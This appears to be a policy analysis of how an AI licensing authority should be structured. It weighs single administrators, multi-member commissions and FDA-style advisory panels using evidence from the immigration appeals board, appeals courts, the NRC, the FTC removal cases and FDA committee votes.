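The US Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews the decisions of immigration judges. Most appeals come from people a judge has ordered to leave the country. From 1988, three-member panels decided almost all cases. In 1999 the Attorney General allowed single members to decide some routine categories of case, and in 2002 a later Attorney General made single-member decisions the norm. Few agencies have replaced groups of decision-makers with individuals on this scale.

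A study for the American Bar Association, summarised by Reentry Net, found that the board granted one appeal in four before the changes and one in ten after them. In asylum cases, the success rate fell from 37% in the 2001 fiscal year to 11% in 2005.

These figures don't show which decisions were right, since the earlier panels could have been too generous. Court rulings offer a partial check. According to *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006), a fact sheet from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the board, federal courts still upheld more than 90% of the board decisions they reviewed, much as they had before. But the share of decisions that people took to court had risen from 5% to about 30%. If the courts overturned 10% of these both before and after, the share of all board decisions they overturned rose from 0.5% to 3%. The number of mistakes found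 can therefore rise sharply even when the board's success rate in court is stable.

The agency suggested that people were going to court to delay deportation because the board had become quicker. Legomsky told Congress that this was highly unlikely (*Written Testimony of Stephen H. Legomsky*, 2008). Since 1996, filing a court case had not automatically stopped a deportation, and courts were reluctant to stop one for a case they considered frivolous. He thought people were most likely going to court because of the 2002 changes combined with a persistent shortage of resources.

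The courts could find only the board's mistakes against immigrants, because the government cannot appeal when the board rules for an immigrant. Court rulings could similarly mislead an AI licensing authority about its own mistakes. A developer has every reason to challenge a refusal, but a wrongful approval might reach a court only if the law let somebody else challenge it.

It is also hard to attribute the fall in success rates to the number of members, because so much else changed in 2002:

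- Members had to uphold many decisions without giving any reasons.
- They could overturn an immigration judge's findings of fact only if these were clearly wrong, whereas before they could judge the facts afresh.
- The board faced new time limits, and its authorised size fell from 23 members to 11.
- The members who lost their seats were those who had ruled most often for immigrants. Between the announcement of the cuts and the naming of those who would go, Legomsky reports, some members' rulings in favour of immigrants "dropped precipitously".

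The missing reasons cannot be the whole explanation. By the 2005 fiscal year, the board issued fewer than a fifth of its decisions without an opinion, yet only 11% of asylum appeals succeeded that year.

For anyone designing a commission, the more important part of the 2002 rule is that it made upholding a deportation order less work than reversing one. A single member could uphold an order alone but usually had to send the case to a panel to reverse it, and members already had too many cases. Panels ruled for asylum applicants in about a third of appeals before the change and in 64% in fiscal years 2003 to 2005, probably because single members were now sending them the decisions that looked wrong. The drop in successful appeals may be due as much to this difference in work as to members deciding without two colleagues. If one AI commissioner could approve a model alone but needed a panel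 to refuse it, the authority would probably approve more models, however careful its members were.

The Justice Department tried to make the asymmetry much greater in 2026 with a rule requiring the board to dismiss every appeal within 15 days unless a member referred it to the full board and a majority voted to consider it. A federal judge set aside that part of the rule in March, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* (2026).

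The 2002 changes cleared cases faster overall, and the number waiting fell from 56,000 in August 2002 to about 28,000 in January 2006. It is much less certain that individual appeals were decided faster. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2012) found that the board sometimes began counting only when a staff member started work on an appeal, and so reported some cases as up to 636 days shorter than they were. Counted in full, appeals subject to the single-member target took an average of 372 days and those subject to the panel target took 361, according to figures quoted in the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). If panels were no slower even with the harder cases, most of the delay must have come from something other than the number of members, such as waiting for files and staff.

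According to the court decision in *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. U.S. Department of Justice*, an auditor called the earlier, more modest change of 1999 "an unqualified success" but warned that there was not yet enough data to judge its effect on the quality of decisions. About two months after that audit, the department proposed the much larger change. It could count finished cases at once, but evidence about mistakes took years to arrive, which is a lesson for other agencies that try out a faster procedure.

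Legomsky's case for panels rests mostly on reasoning. He reasons that three people are less likely than one to miss an error, that they can deliberate, and that a member with extreme views cannot decide a case alone. The board's history is consistent with these arguments, but too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of panels.

### One judge from the other party

Research on US federal appeals courts comes closer to isolating the effect of a single colleague. These courts usually assign three judges to a case more or less at random, so researchers can compare how different panels decide broadly similar cases.

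Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller published one such study in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1998. They examined how the appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied a doctrine, since abandoned, requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In some cases, Republican appointees held the majority and could be expected to dislike the agency's policy. Panels of three Republican appointees upheld the agency in 33% of these cases. Panels with one Democratic appointee upheld it in 62%, even though the two Republican appointees could have outvoted that judge.

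Cross and Tiller called a judge in the minority a potential whistleblower, because that judge can write a dissent showing that the majority has ignored the law, and a higher court may read it. That possibility gives the majority a reason to follow the doctrine even if nobody dissents.

In a 2004 study of several thousand votes by appeals judges, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Lisa Ellman found that in areas such as sex discrimination and environmental regulation, judges voted in a more partisan way when both their colleagues came from their own party, and less so when both came from the other. In cases on abortion and the death penalty, judges voted much the same way whoever sat beside them, perhaps because they held firmer convictions.

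These studies are good evidence that one dissimilar member can change a group's decisions without winning a vote, but weaker evidence that the new decisions are better. A judge who gives way to two colleagues may have learned something or may only want to avoid an argument. Cross and Tiller's study comes closer to measuring quality because the doctrine supplied a standard for checking the panel's decisions. An AI authority would get the same benefit only if the law set a test specific enough for a dissenter to show that the majority had failed to apply it. A test such as "Benefits should outweigh catastrophic risk" would help a dissenter less, because the majority can estimate a lower risk.

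### When discussion fails

Psychologists have found that groups often fail to use facts that only some of their members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the strongest overall record. In other groups, the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, so each saw only some of them. These groups still had all the information between them, but fewer than a quarter chose the strongest candidate.

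Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of it. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Probability explains part of the problem. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact known to only one will come up 30% of the time. The discussion then mostly repeats what everyone already knew, which also makes members more confident in it.

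In a licensing case, a biologist might be the only one of five commissioners who sees that a model's answer to one test question removes a real obstacle to making a pathogen. The other four know that the model's average score is good. If the commissioners talk mainly about the average, they could approve the model unanimously even though one of them knew a fact that should have prevented approval.

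Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leans. Lombardelli and colleagues cite experiments by James Stoner in 1961 and David Myers in 1982 that found this effect, known as group polarization. Stoner's groups chose bolder options than their members had chosen alone, one form of polarization that he called a "risky shift". Members think of more arguments for the side that most of them already favour, and some take stronger positions to compare well with their peers.

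Under majority rule, members falling in line with the majority may not change a decision, since the side that was ahead would have won anyway. It matters more when approval takes four or five votes. A commission that starts out three to two in favour should refuse the licence under such a rule, but if discussion turns the vote into five to nothing, the legislature's higher threshold gives no extra protection. The Princeton students who fell in line once three or four others agreed behaved this way, although the pressure to conform in a student game is presumably mild.

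Early disagreement seems to help groups. Lombardelli and colleagues also cite Jay Hall's 1971 experiments, in which the groups that did best on complex tasks were often those that agreed least at the start. Irving Janis's 1972 study of US foreign policy found that close-knit groups under a strong leader could make decisions that most members disagreed with, especially when short of time. A licensing commission with a dominant chair and a statutory deadline would run the same risk.

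### How far the results carry to licensing

Students in the interest-rate experiments played dozens of rounds in an afternoon and saw their score after each. An AI licensing authority might decide a handful of major applications a year and never learn whether it was right. Nobody sees what a refused model would have done, and if an approved model causes no harm, it may have been safe or the public may have been lucky.

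Without feedback, a group is more likely to keep the benefit of majority voting than the benefit of learning from colleagues. Three sound members can outvote two careless ones even if no one ever learns the right answer. But the LSE students could see what happened to the economy after each vote and work out whose approach to copy. Without that feedback, commissioners would have to judge each other by their arguments or reputations.

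The experiments also gave every player the same goal. Estimating the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe resembles the students' task, since there is a fact to get right. Deciding how much benefit would justify that chance is a different kind of task, because commissioners could disagree about it however good their evidence was. The laboratory results are therefore stronger support for having several people estimate the risk than for having several people decide what risk is acceptable.

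The immigration board and the appeals courts are more realistic tests than a student game because they involve professionals making decisions with serious consequences. But the board handles more than 40,000 new appeals and other matters a year, and both bodies can look up how similar cases were decided. An authority licensing the first models with some new ability would have few precedents, so a dissenter would find it harder to show that the majority had broken with past practice.

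The hidden-profile studies resemble licensing more closely than the others do in that their groups typically make a single decision without feedback, and the important facts are scattered among the members. Students in these studies often have to rely on memory, while commissioners could keep the documents in front of them and take weeks over a decision. But a file of several thousand pages tends to be divided among specialists, which can leave the important facts scattered again.

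## Choosing between one administrator and a commission

No study has compared how often single administrators and commissions decide wrongly when they do the same regulatory job. Such a comparison would be difficult because Congress tends to give the two kinds of agency different work and few licensing decisions have a known right answer. Advocates of each form have relied on experience and reasoning, and have argued less about error than about who answers for a decision, whether policy stays consistent and how quickly an agency acts.

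### The case for one administrator

James Landis championed independent regulatory agencies in the 1930s and sat on three of them. By December 1960, when he reported to President-elect Kennedy, he believed they were failing, above all because they were slow. The Federal Power Commission had estimated that it could not catch up with its natural gas cases until 2043, even with three times the staff. Landis wanted the commissions' chairs to have more control over staff and business, and an office under the President to coordinate the agencies' policies, but he did not ask Kennedy to abolish the commissions.

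The gas cases are weak evidence against a five-member commission. The commission was setting prices for thousands of producers one at a time, and it later switched to regional prices while it still had five members.

In 1971 an advisory council to President Nixon, chaired by the businessman Roy Ash, went further than Landis. The Ash Council argued that nobody is clearly responsible for what a commission does, that members who have to bargain with each other make slow and inconsistent policy, and that good managers avoid such jobs. It proposed single administrators, answerable to the President, for transport, securities, energy and consumer protection, but wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to keep several members because it thought broadcasting too sensitive to put under one person. Congress did not adopt the plan. The council's reason for that exception could also apply to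 AI, since many people now get their information from the models that an authority would license.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 turned the argument from efficiency to safety. President Carter appointed an inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively. The inquiry proposed replacing the five commissioners with one administrator, who would serve a long term that did not coincide with the President's but could be removed by the President at any time. The proposal still included a check on the administrator, since an outside committee would review the agency's performance.

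Kemeny's inquiry also blamed ex parte rules, which restrict private contact with people involved in a case, for cutting the commissioners off from licensing. The NRC noted in its analysis of the proposal that such rules might also isolate a single administrator from the industry. Congress could have relaxed the rules without changing the number of people in charge.

Alexander Hamilton wrote that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", a line that Chief Justice John Roberts quotes in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). This argument has less force against a commission that publishes each member's vote, although members can still blame one another for a delay or a vague compromise. Clear responsibility can also distort decisions. A single administrator who licenses AI models would take all the blame for a catastrophe but very little for refusing a safe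 model, and so would have a reason to refuse too often. A president who wanted the industry to grow could push the administrator toward approval.

### What Carter did instead

Carter kept the five commissioners and strengthened their chair. Carter (1980) told Congress in March that the commission could concentrate on making policy and deciding cases once it no longer had to manage the staff. Under *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), the chair prepares the budget and appoints and removes most of the staff without a vote. The chair must still follow the commission's general policies and decisions, but can act alone in an emergency at a particular plant.

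Congress's auditors agreed with much of Kemeny's diagnosis. GAO's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* summarizes their view that the NRC had been complacent in its first five years, and that its commissioners had set no measurable goals and had not clearly defined their own role. The auditors thought Congress should strengthen the chair if it kept the commission.

The commission opposed the plan. In *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, its chairman, Ahearne, presented its view that the change would cause "friction and distrust" without making plants safer, but made clear that he disagreed. Carter amended the plan in May to give the commissioners a say in four more senior appointments. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan* (1980), he described the aim as stronger management that preserved "the advantages of the Commission form".

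Some critics still consider this a mistake. A 2025 opinion article in City Journal called on Congress to abolish the NRC, and quoted an old description of it as "a headless agency that lacks the direction and vitality" to police the industry. But the argument for a single administrator tends to combine managing the staff with deciding on licences, and Carter's arrangement separates the two. One person can manage a staff of scientists and still have only one vote in five on whether to grant a licence.

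### The case for a commission

In 1949 a commission on government organisation led by former President Herbert Hoover defended the commission form. Its task force on regulatory agencies reasoned that a decision is less likely to be arbitrary if several people of equal standing must discuss it and a majority must agree. Members also bring different experience, and if their terms end in different years, the agency never loses all its leaders at once. The Hoover Commission nevertheless wanted chairs to run the staff, so it agreed with Landis on management.

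Later scholars added arguments about members from the minority party. US law often limits the president's party to a bare majority of a commission's seats, such as three of five. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) describes a theory that minority members help Congress monitor an agency, because they will alert lawmakers if the majority departs from what Congress wants. Under another theory, a mix of views counteracts group polarization. Critics reply that party rules force presidents to rely on their opponents to carry out the law.

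Both sides made these arguments about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 with a single director. The director served a five-year term, and the president could dismiss the director only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Supporters wanted an agency that could act decisively, and noted that one official already headed the main regulator of national banks. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm any director until Congress replaced the post with a board. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, later argued that commissioners check one another, which partly makes up for the president's lack of control over them, while a single director whom the president cannot dismiss at will lacks both checks.

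In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down the law that protected the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from being dismissed at will. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission, but Congress left it with one director, whom the president could now dismiss at will. In February 2025 a new acting director, who needed no one else's vote, told the staff to stop most of their work.

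This episode supports the claim that commissions provide more continuity, but commissions also change direction. Justice Sonia Sotomayor writes in her *Slaughter* dissent that no one can seriously doubt that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) changed its priorities under each of four recent presidents, even though the law still protected its members from dismissal.

### How commissions behave

A president can satisfy a party-balance rule by appointing a member of the other party who agrees with the president. A 1976 report for the Senate found that neither Republican nor Democratic presidents had filled the other party's seats with "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of that party. Feinstein and Hemel tested whether this was still true. They used campaign donations to estimate the politics of 578 people whom six presidents had appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. Their scale ran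 from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative).

Under Carter, the average ideological gap between appointees from the president's party and those from the other party was 0.80. It grew under every later president and reached 1.92 under Obama. From 2000 to 2014, Democratic appointees had almost the same views whether a Democratic or a Republican president appointed them, and the same was true of Republican appointees.

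The gap was no wider when the president's opponents controlled the Senate, so pressure from senators does not seem to explain it. Feinstein and Hemel think a shortage of candidates is more likely, because there are now few qualified liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats. They caution that they measured members' views and did not test whether agencies with more varied members work better.

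The evidence also has a gap for an AI authority, because a score based on donations is a poor guide to how likely someone thinks a model is to cause a catastrophe. Republicans and Democrats have sponsored frontier AI bills together, so a three-to-two party split would not guarantee disagreement about risk. It might produce more disagreement about how much risk the public should accept for a given benefit. Reserving seats for different kinds of expertise would be a more direct way to get different readings of the evidence.

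Party does affect votes in at least one agency. Feinstein and Hemel cite an unpublished 2007 study by Daniel Ho, which found that FCC commissioners' party strongly predicted their votes, even among those appointed by presidents of the same party.

Comparable figures on how often commissions split are hard to find. If five members judged independently and were each right 80% of the time, they would vote unanimously only 33% of the time. A commission that is nearly always unanimous could be deciding easy cases, or its members could be settling their differences before they vote or relying on the same staff paper. If they are relying on the same paper, the extra votes add little information.

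The chair of a five-member commission has much more influence than a single vote would give, and the president often chooses the chair. Chairs usually direct the staff and decide what the commission votes on and when. The chair of an AI authority could therefore delay an application without voting against it, or call a vote on it before a second set of tests was ready.

The risk was visible at the NRC in 2010 and 2011, when its chair, Gregory Jaczko, moved to end the staff's review of a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The agency's inspector general found that he had not been forthcoming with some of the other commissioners about his intentions. All four other commissioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, later complained to the White House about how he ran the agency, and he resigned in 2012.

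The episode supports arguments for both a single administrator and a commission. Each commissioner had an equal vote and a legal right to information, but the chair's control of the staff weakened both. A single administrator, however, would have had no colleagues of equal rank to complain. An AI authority could limit the chair's control by letting any two members put an item on the agenda or order a test, and by requiring staff to send their reviews to every member at the same time.

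### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the Federal Reserve exception

The case for a commission assumes that members can disagree with the president and keep their jobs. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he accused them of none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

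Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. In his view, officials who use that power are the president's assistants, and the president cannot answer for assistants whom he cannot dismiss. The FTC uses executive power because it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court, so Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from removal. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

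Roberts also denied that the old protections had kept politics out, arguing that officials shielded from the president often become more dependent on Congress. Sotomayor replied that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision to build agencies whose decisions would not depend only on who was in office. She named the NRC among the agencies that the ruling would probably bring under the president's control.

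The ruling formally covers only the FTC. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer give for-cause removal protection to the members of any commission that uses executive power, which includes enforcing an act of Congress against private parties. A federal authority that refused licences to AI developers would almost certainly be using executive power.

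On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. They held that the President had to tell her what the evidence was and give her a chance to respond. They also upheld the law that lets a president remove a governor only for cause, reasoning that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the national banks of 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control.

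The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that this is the only exception so far, and that the Court may look for similar precedents from the founding era before it allows others. AI licensing has no obvious precedent of that kind. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

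Roberts also writes in *Cook* that if a governor could lose the job over any alleged misstep, the threat would "weigh on him as he decided what to say and how to vote". Members of an AI commission would lack a governor's protection from dismissal and would presumably feel the same pressure.

### What is left when a president can dismiss dissenters

A commission would still reduce error in cases that the president ignored. Suppose the president takes a firm position on one application in five and is right 80% of the time, and every commissioner votes the president's way in those cases to keep their job. In all other cases, each of the five commissioners judges independently and is also right 80% of the time. The commission would be wrong in 8.6% of cases, compared with 5.8% if its members' jobs were secure and 20% for one administrator. If the president took a position on every application,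 the commission would do no better than the administrator.

Presidents are more likely to take an interest in frontier models than in most licensing decisions. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

Congress can still write the voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests setting a quorum or requiring more than a simple majority. On a commission with a three-to-two party split, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority party a veto. But the wording of such a rule matters a great deal once a president can remove commissioners. In the table, two of five commissioners want to approve a model and three want to refuse it. The president, who wants approval, dismisses two of the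 three opponents.

| Votes needed to approve | Before the dismissals | After the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting, with a quorum of three | Refused, 2–3 | Approved, 2–1 |
| Three votes, even if seats are empty | Refused | Cannot approve until one new supporter joins |
| Four votes, even if seats are empty | Refused | Cannot approve until two new supporters join |

The NRC follows the rule in the first row, so a president could reverse one of its decisions just by dismissing two members. Under either of the other rules, the president would need the Senate to confirm new members.

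Whether this safeguard works depends on what happens if the authority does nothing. If developers need a licence before release, a model stays off the market when the authority lacks the votes to approve it. If developers may release a model unless the authority stops them, a rule requiring four votes helps a president who wants the model released, because the president can block an order to stop it by dismissing two of the five members.

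The law on vacancies also favours a commission somewhat. When the head of an agency leaves, the president can usually install an acting head at once, without a Senate vote. The vacancies law does not allow this for members of a commission that runs an independent agency. This exemption might not apply if Congress put the commission inside the Commerce Department, where the current bills would put their regulators.

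The ruling could also affect an authority's staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court's language was exceptionally broad and did not exempt the rules that protect many federal workers from arbitrary dismissal. The Congressional Research Service treats this as an open question. If scientists could lose their jobs over an unwelcome safety review, all five commissioners might receive the same softened report, just as a single administrator might.

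### Ways to restore some independence

Thomas proposes moving the main decisions to a private board, supervised by a government agency, on the model of FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers. Only the board, not the president, could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups. The board would approve rules and hear disputes, and a professional staff would carry out the tests and audits.

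The president would keep considerable influence through the supervising agency. Courts do not let a private body's rules bind companies without government approval, so the agency would have to approve every rule. A developer that lost before the board could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC, which supervises FINRA, had a chance to review the decision. An AI board could face the same limit on revoking licences.

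Under Thomas's plan, a president could still get a refusal reversed, but only by having the agency overrule the board on appeal, not by quietly replacing the members who had voted to refuse. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons when it makes rules, but he proposes no such duty when it decides appeals. Another drawback is that companies that need the board's approval would choose some of its members.

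Party-balance rules formally survive *Slaughter*. No court has ever found them unconstitutional, according to a post on the legal blog Take Care, although some lawyers argue that they restrict the president's power of appointment too much. But Sotomayor notes that a president can now evade them by dismissing every commissioner from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two members left, both Republicans. A rule that caps the president's party at three seats does not require the president to fill the other two. Congress could add that the commission may not approve a licence without a vote from each party, but a president could then block every approval by leaving the minority seats empty.

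Staggered terms have lost force for the same reason, since a president can end any of them early. They still make dismissals less urgent, because a president who can expect a majority soon has less to gain from them. On a commission of five with seven-year terms, a seat opens every 1.4 years on average. If a party-balance rule had limited the outgoing president's party to three seats, a new president would wait about 1.4 years on average for one of those three to open and so gain a majority. If that party held all five, the average wait for the three vacancies needed would be 3.5 years. Feinstein and Hemel argue on similar grounds that party-balance rules threaten a sitting president less than critics suppose. In 2025, however, Trump dismissed the FTC's Democrats even though his nominee for the fifth seat, who would have given him a majority, was already awaiting Senate confirmation.

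A duty to publish reasons is more legally secure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agency decisions. Congress could require the authority to explain each licence, answer the main objections and publish the test results. The same duty would work for a single administrator, so it is not a reason to prefer a commission.

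Congress could also try to make the president explain dismissals. Federal law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. After *Slaughter*, courts are less certain to uphold such a requirement.

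*Slaughter* concerns only the US president's powers, so other countries and many US states are free to protect commissioners from dismissal. European Union law requires each member state to have an independent data protection authority, and the government may dismiss its members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. However, the EU gave enforcement of its rules for the most powerful AI models to the European Commission, its own executive, instead of an independent body.

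A law that protects commissioners from removal may not protect the chair's position. In late 2007 Canada's nuclear regulator refused to let a reactor restart until its operator had completed safety upgrades. The reactor produced much of the world's supply of medical isotopes, and Parliament passed an emergency law to restart it. In January 2008 the government removed Linda Keen as the regulator's president but left her on the commission as an ordinary member. A federal court upheld the removal the following year because the law protected her seat as a commissioner but not her position as president. A country that wanted an independent AI commission would have to protect both, since the chair usually controls the staff and the agenda.

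## Expert panels called case by case, as at the US drug regulator

The law can let a licensing authority choose when to consult outside experts, whether one administrator or a commission makes the decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called advisory committees at its own discretion since the 1960s. A single commissioner heads the agency, and companies need its approval before they sell a new drug. If Congress gave AI licensing to an official in the Commerce Department and let that official decide whether to consult experts, the arrangement would be much like the FDA's.

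### How a panel meeting works

The FDA chooses which applications go to a panel, and most do not. It mainly consults panels on important new types of medicine and on especially difficult decisions, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Under a 2007 law, before the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either consult a committee or summarise in its decision letter why it did not.

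*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) counts 31 committees, each for a field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. A committee typically has nine permanent members, whom the commissioner appoints for one to four years. The agency can add temporary voting members who know the disease in question, and representatives of patients, consumers or industry may also take part.

The company and the FDA's staff write briefing papers on the evidence, and the agency posts them online at least two business days before the meeting. The staff also write the questions the panel will vote on. They may ask whether the drug works, whether it is safe, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and a member can answer yes to one question and no to another.

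At the meeting, the company presents its case, FDA reviewers present their own analysis, and panel members question both. The public, often patients and their families, has at least an hour to speak. The panel then discusses the FDA's questions, and its members vote simultaneously and explain their votes for the record. The FDA treats the result as advice and can decide either way.

Federal law requires the US drug regulator's advisory committee meetings to be open except in unusual circumstances. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that only two of 409 meetings were closed. An AI panel would probably have to meet in private more often, because its members could hardly discuss in public how a model helps someone make a pathogen.

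### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA's drug committees held 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. Daval and colleagues compared 298 votes with what the agency later did and found that they matched in 262 cases (88%). The table shows the votes on new drugs. Its third column leaves out eight early votes because a panel later voted on the same drug again.

| Panel's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 | Median wait, if approved |
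|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) | 74 days |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 700 days |

The FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that panels had opposed, but seldom soon after the vote. Many approvals came years later, when the company may have had new evidence. The agency rarely asked panels to review such evidence. In twelve years, only eight meetings reconsidered a drug that a panel had already voted on. Panels had opposed six of the eight drugs the first time and supported all six the second time, so their members seem to change their minds.

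Some agreement would occur by chance. Panels supported 71% of the new drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78%, so votes unrelated to the decisions would still have matched them 62% of the time. The actual 88% is well above that, but it would be more impressive if the panels and the agency had each said yes only half the time. It also leaves out some disagreements. Daval and colleagues counted a vote as positive if the panel supported any use of a drug, so the FDA could approve a wider use than the panel wanted and still appear to agree.

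Concordance stayed fairly steady, but the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings on new drugs fell from 26 to 8. Daval and colleagues suggest that the resources needed to prepare for meetings may have discouraged the agency from holding them, or that it was relying more on its own reviewers. The pandemic may have contributed, but the FDA did hold meetings online.

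### Three explanations for the agreement

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for a high rate of agreement between the FDA and its panels: the panel persuades the agency, the panel predicts what the agency already planned to do, or the agency arranges the meeting to get the answer it wants. The rate alone does not show what the FDA would have done without a panel.

There is little direct evidence that panels persuade the agency. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 studies of such influences, but researchers tried to estimate the effect of panel votes, rather than count agreements, in only one of them. In that study, Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer (2011) found that the FDA was more likely to approve a drug, and approved it sooner, when a larger share of the panel voted for it. They adjusted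 for several differences between drugs, but a drug with better trial results tends to get more support from both the panel and the agency, and no statistical adjustment can fully remove that effect.

A panel may have persuaded the FDA to approve a melanoma treatment called RP1, which the agency had refused twice. In July 2026, FDA scientists told the panel that the company had not clearly shown that the treatment worked. The panel supported RP1 by ten votes to three, BioPharma Dive reported, and the agency approved it a week later. But the officials who had led the agency during the refusals had left by then, and their successors had chosen to reopen the question, so they might have approved RP1 without a panel.

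The prediction theory is plausible because panel members read the agency's analysis before they vote. Two bodies that judged independently and were each right 80% of the time would agree in only 68% of cases. To agree in 88% of cases, each would have to be right about 94% of the time. The panel and the agency more likely agree because they share evidence, and therefore also share its errors.

The day before the RP1 vote, the same committee considered deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting illness. The company had changed key parts of its analysis plan after the last patient's last visit, so FDA staff went back to an early version of the plan, under which the result was not statistically significant. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) recounts that members worried about how much the result depended on data from a few patients,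 and that they voted nine to three that the trial did not show that the therapy worked. The staff may have been right, but the panel heard the objection from the agency it was advising, so its vote was not an independent confirmation.

The deramiocel meeting also illustrates how much the wording of a question can matter. The company complained that the FDA had asked about a narrower use than the one in its application and had not asked the panel to weigh benefits against risks, according to Horak's *FDA advisers reject evidence for Duchenne heart therapy*. The company had an obvious reason to complain, having just lost the vote. But Daval and colleagues found that the wording of questions on the same kind of decision varied substantially from meeting to meeting, though they could not tell how much this affected the votes.

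An AI authority could test whether its panels influence its decisions or only predict them by having staff file a provisional decision before each panel meets. If panels persuaded the authority, some decisions would change after an unfavourable vote. Otherwise, the final decision would almost always match the provisional one. These filings would not reveal whether the authority had chosen cases and questions to suit itself, which is a reason to have someone else choose them.

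### Whether meetings make the advice more accurate

Canen and Iaryczower have made the most thorough attempt to estimate how often panels are right. They used transcripts of 361 meetings between 2007 and March 2020, covering 803 questions and 10,390 individual votes. They trained a statistical model on the reasons members gave for their votes, to learn which words went with yes votes and which with no votes. They divided what the presenters said into passages of 300 terms and used the model to score how favourable each passage was to approval.

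They then treated each meeting as a series of noisy signals about whether a product is good, meaning safe and effective. Let s be a passage's score, G and B the average scores for good and bad products, and σ² the variance of scores around those averages. Members track the log-odds that the product is good, which is the logarithm of the chance that it is good divided by the chance that it is bad. By Bayes' rule, each passage changes the log-odds by

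[(G − B)/σ²] × [s − (G + B)/2].

For the cancer drugs committee, the estimates are 0.53 for G, 0.23 for B and 0.47 for σ. A typical passage about a good drug multiplies the odds by 1.23, so a member who started at 50% moves to 55%, and ten such passages would bring them to 89%. The meeting continues until enough members want to stop or time runs out. Each member then votes yes if their belief is above a personal threshold, which depends on how bad they think it is to approve a bad product or refuse a good one.

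By these estimates, seven of 15 committees make the correct recommendation in a typical case more than 80% of the time, and four do so less than half the time. The weak results come almost entirely from members' thresholds for recommending approval rather than from poor information. The antimicrobial and endocrine committees support nearly all good products but also many bad ones, while the heart drugs committee reliably rejects bad products but also rejects many good ones. An AI authority could therefore get poor advice from well-informed experts if they weighed the two errors, approving bad systems and rejecting good ones, very differently from the legislature.

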